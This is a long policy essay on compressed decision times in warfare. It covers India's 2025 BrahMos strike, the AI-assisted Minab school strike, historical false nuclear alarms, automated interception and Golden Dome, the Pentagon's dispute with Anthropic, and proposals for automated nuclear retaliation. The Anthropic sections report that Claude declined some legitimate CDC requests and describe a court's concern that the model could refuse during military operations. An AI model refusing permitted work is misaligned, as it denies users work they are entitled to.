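During four days of fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at targets including Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, where Pakistan's army has its headquarters. That July, Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said that Pakistan's forces had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the missile heading for the base might be nuclear, according to News Arena's *Had 30–45 sec to react to India’s BrahMos strike* (2025).

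The Week (2025) and NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* gave the same figure, but all three reports rely on Sanaullah's account. He was not an officer on duty that night, and his government had an interest in portraying India's attack as reckless.

The figure is at least physically plausible. BrahMos flies at up to about three times the speed of sound, or roughly 1 km/s, so it covers 30 to 45 km in that time. By the horizon formula given earlier, a radar on flat ground at the target would first detect the missile at that distance if it were flying at a height of 70 to 160 m.

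BrahMos is supersonic, so India could create a deadline of under a minute without a hypersonic weapon, by firing a low-flying missile from close by. A hypersonic cruise missile has to fly much higher, so it might give the same radar more warning. The uncertainty about the warhead applies to both missiles. CISS, a Pakistani think tank, argues that BrahMos is inherently able to carry a nuclear warhead. CISS is also an interested party, but what Pakistani officers believe about the missile matters in a crisis even if they are wrong.

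India and Pakistan had faced a similar problem in March 2022, when India accidentally launched a BrahMos missile into Pakistan during maintenance. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the missile was conventional, and India reportedly did not alert Pakistan during the crisis. India made no public statement for two days, SIPRI says. Pakistan may not have tracked the missile correctly. It did not retaliate then, and it did not use nuclear weapons in 2025.

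Pakistan did not have to decide on nuclear retaliation in 30 seconds, although Sanaullah called it dangerous to have to decide anything that fast. The explosion would reveal within a minute whether the warhead was nuclear. A government needs to know sooner only if it plans to launch before impact or fears that the first warhead will destroy its ability to respond. The episode is evidence of how short a warning can be, but not of reliance on AI, since Sanaullah did not mention any machine that assessed the warhead.

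### Minab, where the attacker set the pace

The people who selected the school in Minab, Iran, as a target were not facing an imminent attack. The United States chose when to start the war and how many targets to strike on the first day, 28 February 2026. It hit more than 1,000 in 24 hours. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, a New Indian Express summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that planners had to assess and approve the targets within days.

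ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. That article reports 156 dead, including 120 pupils, while The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that at least 123 children were killed. Much of what the public knows about the cause comes from anonymous officials.

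Their accounts agree that old information was central to the mistake. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that the military had used outdated coordinates and mistaken the school for part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base. The New Indian Express adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, and confidence that it was military remained high throughout. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

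The US military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps rank targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the work on target lists that had once taken hours. No published evidence shows that AI independently chose the Minab school or decided to attack it.

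Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials also told Bloomberg some staff relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

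CNN's sources described almost the opposite failure. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true, particularly if they concern different software. Palantir's new tools might prevent the first failure but would do little about commanders who ignore warnings because they are in a hurry.

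Minab is weak evidence that a missile attack forces people to rely on AI, because the planners could have removed a doubtful target from the list without exposing their own forces to an incoming missile. It is better evidence that an organisation can put itself under the same pressure when no missile is incoming, though an incoming missile would make that pressure harder to avoid.

### Why people caught some errors

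The six false identifications, leaving aside the repeat alarm of 6 June 1980, compare as follows:

| Incident | Time to decide | Was the equipment right? | What people did | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | 6 to 8 minutes, on differing accounts | No | Took precautions, did not retaliate | Satellites and radars showed no attack |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | Alarm lasted about 30 minutes | No | Took precautions, did not retaliate | Satellites and radars showed no attack |
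| Petrov, 1983 | About 5 minutes | No | Rejected the alert | None yet |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Under 7 minutes | Yes | Misread the data and fired | Little use of other evidence |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | No | Followed it and fired | Poor communications |
| Tehran, 2020 | 10 seconds, by Iran's account | No, after the crew misaligned it | Followed it and fired | No reply from superiors |

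In 2003 and 2020, people died because crews acted on wrong information from their equipment, and in 1988 people died because a crew failed to act on accurate data. A commander who simply told crews to trust their equipment more, or less, would make one kind of accident less likely and the other more likely.

People caught the false nuclear alarms when they had several minutes, permission to doubt the warning and usually a second source to check, though Petrov had no second source. The *Vincennes* crew also had minutes but still misidentified the aircraft. After the 1980 alarms, the Pentagon made permission to doubt more formal by requiring the NORAD commander to determine that the country was under attack before the forces went beyond basic precautions. Patriot crews in 2003, by contrast, had learned largely to trust their system.

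The decisions differed in the risk of waiting as well as in the number of minutes available. The American officers who waited in 1979 and 1980 still had submarines that could retaliate later, whereas an air-defence crew that waited might have died. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of time from the effect of fear. In a hypersonic attack, both time pressure and fear would push an interceptor crew towards firing.

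Gliders would also weaken the radar check that worked in 1979. If satellites report a large ballistic attack but radars show nothing by the time the warheads should be in view, the report is probably false. Gliders come into radar view later than ballistic warheads, so an empty radar screen would be much weaker evidence that a reported glider attack was false.

These incidents are a biased sample. Treat the alarms of November 1979, 3 June 1980, 6 June 1980 and September 1983 as four independent trials, none of which led to a launch. By the usual 95% standard, this record cannot rule out a chance of launch as high as 53% per alarm, because

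(1 − 0.53)⁴ ≈ 0.05

The true chance was probably far lower, since nobody woke President Carter. But the calculation shows that the four lucky outcomes prove little by themselves. They are also a biased sample, because a nuclear war might have left no historians to count the other cases.

Governments have kept other cases secret. The public did not learn of a six-second false alarm on 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published Brown's memo in 2012. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, wrote that US warning failures continued after 1980 without setting off alerts. Much less is known about warning failures in other nuclear states.

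The evidence on air-defence crews has the opposite bias. Investigators study a crew's decision closely when it kills the wrong people, but rarely when the crew was right to trust its equipment or to overrule it. The incidents show that people under pressure can wrongly trust their equipment or wrongly overrule it, but not how often they do either.

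## Delegation and its degrees: letting a machine fire the interceptors

The fourth premise is that people must delegate any time-critical response to machines. This is easiest to defend for interception, because an interceptor launched too late is useless, the crew usually wants only to stop a missile already on its way, and armed forces have let machines do this job for decades. If the premise fails for interception, it is unlikely to hold for more serious responses.

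### Five roles for the machine

Suppose a radar is tracking a missile on its way to an air base. The software could have any of five roles in the response:

| Role | What the machine does | What a person does | Place of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows the track and the likely target | Chooses a response and fires | In the loop |
| Recommends | Proposes an interceptor and a firing time | Accepts, changes or rejects the proposal, and fires | In the loop |
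| Acts on approval | Prepares the shot and fires once approved | Approves each shot | In the loop |
| Acts unless stopped | Announces the shot and fires after a countdown | Can stop the shot | On the loop |
| Acts alone within set limits | Fires at anything that meets set criteria | Sets the limits and switches the mode on | Out of the loop |

A person is in the loop if she must approve each action, on the loop if she can stop an action already under way, and out of the loop if she can do neither. Delegation begins when a person is on the loop, because the machine may then fire unless somebody stops it.

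If the operator does nothing, perhaps because she is injured, confused or busy with another missile, a machine that needs her approval holds its fire, while one that she can only veto shoots. Designers have to decide whether they would rather risk failing to fire at a real threat or firing by mistake.

People set limits even on a machine that acts alone, such as the area it covers, the minimum speed of its targets or the hours it operates. A commander can set those limits days before an attack, with help from engineers and lawyers. She has far more time to think than an operator would have during the attack, but she has to imagine every case in advance, including unusual ones.

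### Approval without time to judge

For a crew defending a base, the number of missiles may matter more than their speed. Take the earlier example of a glider that comes into radar view about 710 km away, flying at 3 km/s. Suppose the crew is willing to hit it as close as 30 km from the base, using an interceptor that averages 1.5 km/s. The crew can then wait for

(710 − 30) / 3 − 30 / 1.5 ≈ 207 seconds

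before it has to fire. The real figure would be lower, because the radar might not detect the glider right at the horizon and a careful crew would want time for a second shot. Still, a minute or two is enough to approve one interception. If twenty gliders arrived together, the same crew would have about ten seconds for each.

At that pace, approval can turn into de facto delegation, because the operator formally approves each action but has no time to assess it. The machine then has, in practice, as much authority as one that acts alone, possibly without the limits its designers would have added if they had expected it to operate this way.

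According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, having reviewers repeat the machine's work defeats much of the purpose of using it, but there is little purpose in having reviewers who do not.

This is a little too simple, because a reviewer can check things the machine has no data on, such as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or a launcher that the crew has just moved. Like a second sensor, she adds most when her mistakes have different causes from the machine's. The article acknowledges that some reviewers catch errors that AI misses, and says commanders should be honest about which reviewers do.

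Commanders could plant errors in exercises to test whether operators catch them. If operators with ten seconds to decide approve nearly all of them, the approval step adds little but delay. It could even do harm if commanders accept looser rules for identifying targets because they believe a person is checking.

The Cipher Brief also warns that an adversary who removes people from the decision will act many times faster than one who keeps them. This warning applies better to cyberattacks, its main example, than to interception. An interceptor crew's deadline depends on the missile's flight time, which is the same whether a person or a machine launched it. A rival's automation would matter mainly if it allowed more missiles to arrive at once.

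### How sure a machine has to be

A standard rule from decision theory shows why a doubtful alarm can justify one response and forbid another. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M the cost of failing to act in a real attack. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and holding back has an expected cost of pM. Acting is therefore better when

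p > F / (F + M)

Only the ratio of F to M matters, so the units can be arbitrary.

Firing an interceptor at a false alarm might waste one missile (F = 1), while failing to fire at a real attack might lose the base and many of the people in it (M = 1,000). The threshold is therefore 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Launching nuclear retaliation before impact would start a nuclear war if the alarm were false (F = 1,000). If submarines can retaliate later, waiting loses comparatively little (M = 10), and the threshold is 1,000/1,010, or about 99%. A 9% chance that an alarm is real, as with the single warning system in the earlier example, is therefore enough to justify firing the interceptor but not launching nuclear retaliation before impact.

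These estimates of harm are invented, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. The 9% alarm would justify firing the interceptor unless a mistaken shot were about a hundred times as harmful as wasting the missile. It would justify retaliation only if waiting through a real attack were about ten times as harmful as starting a nuclear war by mistake.

M should include only the damage that acting would prevent, so if an interceptor hits half the time, M halves and the threshold rises to about 0.2%. F rises as the stock of interceptors falls, and a battery that fired once at every alarm with a 9% chance of being real would use about eleven interceptors for each real missile. F is also much higher if the object on the screen could be an airliner.

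The rule makes delegation easier to defend for interceptors, although it does not settle whether a person or a machine should apply it. Once commanders have weighed the consequences, a machine can compare a probability with a threshold in milliseconds. The commanders still have to judge whether the machine's probability is right, and a crisis may make it less reliable.

### Automatic fire at sea and on land

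Militaries have let machines fire at incoming missiles since long before modern AI. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980, can search for, track and shoot at a target without a person ordering it to engage that target. Its shells are effective to roughly 1.5 km, which a missile at the speed of sound covers in under five seconds, too little time for a sailor to usefully approve each burst.

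The Aegis system, which the *Vincennes* carried, has several modes. A crew can fire each missile by hand or allow the system to engage targets that match criteria such as speed, altitude and direction. Patriot also has an automatic mode.

Phalanx supports the premise for the last few seconds of a missile's flight, even if the missile is not hypersonic. The delegation is tolerable because the gun has a short range, the crew turns on the automatic mode only when it expects danger, and most objects that fly straight at a warship at high speed are weapons. Friendly aircraft are still at risk despite those limits. Patriot shot down allied aircraft in 2003, which shows how a false identification can make F much larger than the price of a missile.

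These systems mostly follow fixed rules, which an engineer can read and a commander can change. Machine learning could help where such rules work badly, for example in telling a manoeuvring missile from a decoy. But a commander knows what a speed limit of 600 m/s means, whereas the rule "fire at whatever the program classifies as hostile" limits fire only to the extent that the program classifies objects correctly.

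### Golden Dome and the first three minutes

Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield for the United States, would use automatic defence on a much larger scale. It aims to put US weapons in space, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI as the shield's command-and-control system takes shape. That role could range from sorting radar tracks to firing the interceptors.

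Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has argued for the more autonomous end of that range. In the Associated Press report, he describes the United States having only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator might be unable to tell what to aim at. An autonomous response, he said, would be low-risk because it would take place in space against something "that's trying to get you".

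The 90 seconds makes more sense as the time available for one particular shot, because it is too short to be the length of the whole attack. A glider takes nearly half an hour to cover 8,100 km, and a missile at Mach 5 travels only about 150 km in 90 seconds. In the earlier simulation, the glide begins about ten minutes after launch, so an interceptor built to hit the weapon in space would have to do so before then. The weapon is easiest to find while its rocket is still burning.

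That moment is short. A large solid-fuelled rocket typically burns for about three minutes. Suppose satellites need 45 seconds to detect it and establish a track, which leaves 135 seconds for the decision and the interceptor's flight. If the interceptor averages 5 km/s, every second of thought costs 5 km of reach:

| Time for a decision | Interceptor's reach | Interceptors needed in orbit |
|---|---|---|
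| None | 675 km | 1 (baseline) |
| 30 seconds | 525 km | 1.7 times as many |
| 60 seconds | 375 km | 3.2 times as many |

The last column assumes that the area each satellite can cover grows with the square of its interceptor's reach. The estimate leaves out the interceptor's acceleration time and the satellites' motion, but it shows that the need for delegation depends partly on the budget. A government could allow a minute for human approval by launching about three times as many interceptors, though it might well refuse to pay for them.

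The approving officer would also need useful information to judge by during that minute. While the engines burn, nobody can be sure where the rocket is going, and the officer may know little more than that satellites have detected a launch.

### The Pentagon's question to Anthropic

Michael's missile scenario came out of a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

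In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

Michael then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to suppose that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them. Would the company refuse because of its ban on autonomous weapons? *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) places the exchange in early December. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. A company spokesman called this "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defence.

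Other accounts differ in their details. In *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, a defence official describes a single intercontinental ballistic missile and a meeting in January. Michael told one version on a podcast in March and another in August. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), a blog post that sides with the Pentagon, reproduces the August version.

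| Account | Attack | Time to respond | Anthropic's reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration sources, in Albergotti | Hypersonic missiles | Not given | Check with the company during the attack |
| Defence official, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | One intercontinental ballistic missile | Not given | Call us and we would work it out |
| Michael in March, in WTOP | Chinese hypersonic missile | 90 seconds | We will give you an exception |
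| Michael in August, in CDR Salamander | Chinese hypersonic missile | Two minutes | Call me |
| Anthropic | Missile attack in general | Not given | Missile defence was allowed in every draft |

Michael's March account supports Anthropic's claim that it offered an exception. Somebody could still have first given the answer he described in August, when he said that twenty people in the room had heard it. Both sides had reason to favor their own version, since Anthropic was fighting the government in court and Michael was defending the decision to blacklist it.

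Michael and Anthropic seem to have disagreed less about delegation than their quarrel suggests. By Michael's account, Anthropic offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for a drone swarm. He rejected making exceptions this way because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for in the next twenty years. Anthropic replied that current AI systems were too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons. Both were willing to automate missile defence but differed over whether the permission should extend to everything else.

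Michael's objection has some merit, because a commander may not have time to work out whether a new threat falls under an existing exception. CDR Salamander compares Anthropic's restrictions to the rules that allied governments imposed on their troops in Afghanistan, which forced planners to keep track of which units could fight. But the scenario makes the broad permission look more necessary than it is. Most military uses of AI do not have a 90-second deadline, and a contract could allow missile defence without allowing autonomous strikes.

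It is also unclear what Claude would do in those 90 seconds. Specialised software guides interceptors by processing radar and infrared data, and Phalanx did something similar without a language model. Claude could more plausibly help write such software or combine reports before an attack.

### What the emails added

The California court released the emails between Michael and Amodei on 30 June 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, concludes from them that the dispute was about whether an AI company could bar the military from certain uses, not about access to Claude.

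According to the court's summary, Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote in January that his proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

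*Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes Michael's reply that Amodei's limits were "just not workable". Michael added that "there is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive".

If that is right, an exception for missile defence would be hard to write, because the same software might guide both interceptors and strikes. But the remark also weakens Michael's case that autonomous interception is low-risk. That case depends on interceptors being defensive and on rivals being able to see that they are.

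### Two courts, two answers

Talks broke down soon afterwards. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Amodei repeated there that Claude could be used to automate missile defence, according to Albergotti. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating it a supply-chain risk. Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so the military could still obtain AI for such uses elsewhere.

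Hegseth issued the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied the company a fair process.

According to her order, Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were also purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technologically, could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, and had no secret way into the software once it was running on national security systems. A commander under hypersonic attack could therefore have used the model without anyone at Anthropic unlocking it, and any dispute over the contract could have been argued later.

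The model might still have refused. This mattered in the other case, which the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit decided 2–1 for the government on 25 September. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon feared people might die if the model refused during an operation.

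There is little evidence of refusals that bears on interceptors. It included a case in which Claude declined requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Lin's order notes that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security users, and that Anthropic worked to fix the problem. But the worry about refusals does not depend on that case. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports the majority's view that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards.

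In terms of the decision rule, Anthropic was mainly worried about F, the harm done when a machine fires and should not, and the appeals court about M, the harm done when a machine fails to act and should. Anyone who delegates an interception has to worry about both. Removing a model's restrictions might make it refuse less often, but would not make it better at recognising a missile.

The two rulings concern different laws, so both remain in effect. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that the California injunction blocks one designation while the other still restricts defence contractors. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the appeal, arguing that a supplier openly enforcing its restrictions was not the kind of risk the law meant.

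On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported that seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic a week later, warning that the ruling could discourage developers from adding safeguards. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) had argued the opposite about the California decision, saying that suppliers create uncertainty in operations when they keep control over lawful military uses.

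The government opposed the rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The court's decision may settle how much a supplier can restrict the Pentagon, but not whether a machine should fire an interceptor without approval.

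### When an interception is a strategic act

Michael's claim that autonomous interception in space is low-risk assumes the machine has correctly identified an attack. If it is wrong, it may destroy another country's rocket in peacetime.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Norway's coast to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar crews like a missile from a US submarine. By most accounts, the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated his nuclear briefcase. Norway had notified Russia of the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Within minutes, the Russians could see that the rocket was not heading for their country.

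An automatic interceptor in orbit would have had to fire before anyone had that information. A shield that attacks during the first three minutes of a rocket's flight has an easier target, but it must act without evidence of the rocket's later path. Advance notices of space launches would help if they reached the software and nobody used one to disguise an attack.

Even rare mistakes would add up. Suppose the shield monitors a hundred foreign space launches a year and mistakes one in a thousand for an attack. It would fire at a harmless rocket about once every ten years. If real attacks came once every 274 years, as in the earlier example, only about 3.5% of its alarms would be real.

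With F = 1 and M = 1,000, the threshold is 0.1%, so the machine would still fire. But F = 1 covers only a wasted interceptor. If mistakenly shooting down a nuclear power's rocket counted as 200, the threshold would rise to about 17%, and neither the 3.5% alarm nor the 9% alarm would justify a shot. F could be higher still if the rocket were carrying astronauts or the two countries were already close to war.

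Switching on automatic mode only in a crisis would avoid many of these mistakes. Leaders would have more reason to believe that a launch was an attack, which makes a shot easier to justify. But a mistaken shot would also be more likely to start a war, so p and F would both rise. Whether automatic fire became more justified would depend on which rose faster.

An interception can have strategic effects even when the target is a real missile. A large ground-based interceptor is a powerful rocket, and a rival's satellites would detect its launch. An interceptor that can hit an accelerating missile from orbit could probably also hit a satellite, so a rival might take a burst of automatic fire as the start of an attack on its warning system. If an interceptor destroyed a rocket's engines but left the warhead intact, the warhead could fall on a country that had no part in the war.

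Some of these dangers would remain if a person approved every shot. An officer with thirty seconds might make the same mistake as the machine, and a rival could fear the shield whoever controlled it. But an officer might know that the supposed missile site was a spaceport with a launch planned for that morning, or that both sides' leaders were about to announce a ceasefire. A machine would account for such facts only if somebody had thought to include them.

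The objection also does not apply to most existing defences. When a ship's gun fires at a missile two kilometres away, it does not matter much where the missile came from, and no government is likely to mistake the burst for a first strike. Golden Dome's designers could let machines fire without approval at warheads falling towards US territory, but require a human to approve shots at rockets rising from another country. They would then need more satellites, or have to let some rockets through the first layer and try to stop the warheads later.

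## Letting a machine order nuclear retaliation

If a machine orders nuclear retaliation by mistake, it starts a nuclear war, which is far worse than wasting an interceptor or destroying a harmless rocket. In August 2019, Lowther and McGiffin nevertheless argued that the United States might need a machine that can order retaliation, which they called a "dead hand" after the nickname of a Soviet system.

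### The proposal

Their argument, which Air University also published, has four steps:

1. Attacks are getting faster. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, land-based missiles about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might take six.
2. The president may therefore be unable to decide in time, or to get an order out if the first missiles damage the command system.
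3. Deterrence depends on the adversary's belief that the United States will certainly retaliate. An adversary that thought it could paralyse the command system might risk an attack.
4. The president should therefore choose the responses in advance and let an AI system detect the attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces.

Lowther and McGiffin were less committed to automated nuclear retaliation than their title suggests. They admitted that AI fails often, and wrote that whether the United States built the system was "not our primary concern". They also listed three alternatives: forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first when an attack seemed imminent, and missiles placed close enough to rivals to give them equally little time to respond.

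Their 2024 restatement in War on the Rocks is more specific. Soon after an election, the president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process the warning data faster and show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming weapons to the closest scenario and itself authorise the response chosen for it. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary.

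The manual mode has some merit. Presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, according to Lowther and McGiffin, so they would face the decision without practice. But a president could attend exercises and think about the options in peacetime without AI.

In automatic mode, the president still chooses the responses, but the machine decides whether an attack is under way and which scenario it resembles. AI has the least evidence from which to learn these judgments. As with automatic interception, the president would have to foresee every unusual case.

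As a safeguard, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed. This would reduce false alarms, though less if the algorithms shared data and therefore errors. It also has a price. Suppose three algorithms each recognise 95% of real attacks and make independent mistakes. All three would recognise only

0.95³ ≈ 86%

of real attacks. The other 14% would go to a person, although the reason for automatic mode is that no person may be alive or have time to decide.

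### Commanders with advance authority

US presidents have pre-delegated some nuclear decisions, meaning they granted authority before a crisis that would take effect when stated conditions were met. They gave that authority to officers rather than machines.

In the mid-1950s, President Eisenhower approved instructions for using nuclear weapons in the air defence of US territory, according to the National Security Archive. He soon supported giving some commanders broader authority to react quickly to other kinds of attack. A 1957 draft of the *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, included in *The President and the Bomb*, limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report to the president immediately.

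In late 1959, Eisenhower approved detailed instructions for top commanders on using nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Censors have removed much of the text, but some conditions are public. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains the instructions to the head of the bomber force. They cover a case in which a nuclear attack on the United States "has in fact occurred", officers have authenticated it by procedures the president approved, and the commander cannot reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A parallel order, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, told that commander to warn aircrews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets.

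According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, the documents suggest that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson continued Eisenhower's instructions, and unnamed sources said in 1998 that some elements still existed. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, write that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances.

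Pre-delegation was clearly dangerous. Communications between Washington and the Pacific commander in Hawaii reportedly failed for part of every day, so losing contact was poor evidence of an attack. The commander's authority to respond also required an authenticated attack, which is a reason to doubt the precedent's value for an automated launch. The instructions to the bomber force let an officer respond after an attack had occurred, but did not let a machine respond to one that sensors had only predicted.

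### What Perimeter did

The Soviet system, officially called Perimeter, is the closest precedent. According to the more careful accounts, it left the last step in launching the Soviet arsenal to people, though popular accounts often describe a machine that could launch the weapons by itself.

According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone turned Perimeter on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its communications link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Klare (2023) likewise writes in *Assessing the Dangers* that Perimeter would inform launch officers, who could then retaliate without further instructions.

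Beudot writes that three duty officers were in the bunker and that the system entered service in 1985 (*Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, an article in a university history journal). Lowther and McGiffin date its entry into service to the late 1980s. The system would have fired command missiles that, in flight, broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles.

Other descriptions make Perimeter sound more automatic. RAND calls it an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. That could be true even with officers in the bunker, since they are not national leaders. The 2024 article in War on the Rocks says the command missiles launch after contact is lost, but doesn't mention the officers. With the officers included, Perimeter is mainly a precedent for pre-delegation with an automatic trigger. The Bulletin of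 the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) reasonably calls it "semiautomated".

Nobody outside the system knows how free the officers were to refuse. They might have treated the machine's signal as an order, especially if they believed Moscow had been destroyed. But they could at least have considered whether an earthquake and a broken cable had triggered the signal.

Perimeter may have reduced the pressure to act fast. Lowther and McGiffin suggest that it gave Soviet leaders the chance to ride out a first strike without losing the ability to retaliate. A leader who trusted the system could dismiss a doubtful warning, because Soviet forces would still respond if the warning proved true and the leader died. The proposed American system, by contrast, could authorise a response while the attacker's missiles were still in flight.

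| Arrangement | Conditions | What orders the launch | Needs an explosion first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US instructions to the bomber force | Authenticated nuclear attack, no contact with the Joint Chiefs | A commander | Apparently yes |
| Perimeter | System on, nuclear explosion detected, no contact with leaders | Officers in a bunker | Yes |
| Proposed US system, automatic mode | System on, incoming weapons matched to a scenario | A machine | No |

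Perimeter apparently still exists. A former commander of Russia's missile forces said it works and has been improved, and Klare cites Russian media reports that it uses some form of AI. Neither claim shows that Russia has removed the officers.

### What a state loses by waiting

A month after the original article, O'Brien (2019) rejected its first premise in *Whither Skynet?*, arguing that hypersonic gliders are slower than intercontinental ballistic missiles over a long flight path and so would give leaders more warning time.

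He is right for some distances. In the simulation described earlier, a glider reached a target 8,100 km away about three minutes before a ballistic warhead. At 10,000 km, close to the limit of its range, the same glider would lose so much speed that it would arrive a few minutes after the warhead. Neither difference is large enough to explain why a president who could make the decision before would now need a machine to make it.

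The cruise missile that arrives in six minutes is a better example of a short deadline, but at about 1.5 km/s it travels only 540 km in that time, so an attacker would have to launch it from near the US coast. Submarines have long been able to launch ballistic missiles from that close.

The president might get no warning at all of an attack by stealthy cruise missiles, and faster decisions would not help with that. If the sensors miss the missiles, a machine that depends on those sensors will not respond either, at least until a warhead detonates.

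A state that can retaliate later does not have to respond quickly, even if it gets very little warning. O'Brien points out that the United States always has ballistic missile submarines at sea. An attacker that destroyed Washington and every missile silo would still have to fear them. A president with such forces can wait for the explosions, find out where the missiles came from, and retaliate hours or days later.

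Lowther and McGiffin thought this option might deter an attack, but objected that it meant accepting the deaths of many Americans, the possible loss of the leadership and damage to the nuclear forces. It might also require expensive changes, such as moving land-based missiles out of silos and onto roads or railways.

The first objection applies almost equally to an automated response. Retaliation does not stop missiles already in flight, so launching it ten minutes earlier would save no one from them. Retaliation could save lives only if it destroyed weapons the attacker had not yet fired, or if the prospect of it prevented the attack. The objection about damage is stronger, because missiles left in their silos may be destroyed. That risk is a reason to rely less on silos, and would be a reason to automate only if the surviving forces would be too few to deter an attack.

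### A president who cannot give the order

Lack of time and loss of the president are separate problems. Giving a living president better information helps only with the lack of time, and naming a successor helps only with the loss of the president.

The United States already has a line of succession if the president dies, but it is difficult to establish who is alive and connect that person to the forces. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, redundant infrastructure and the ability to refuel the president's aircraft in flight, which would give the president more hours in relative safety. These measures address the second premise, and their failure during a false alarm would not kill anyone.

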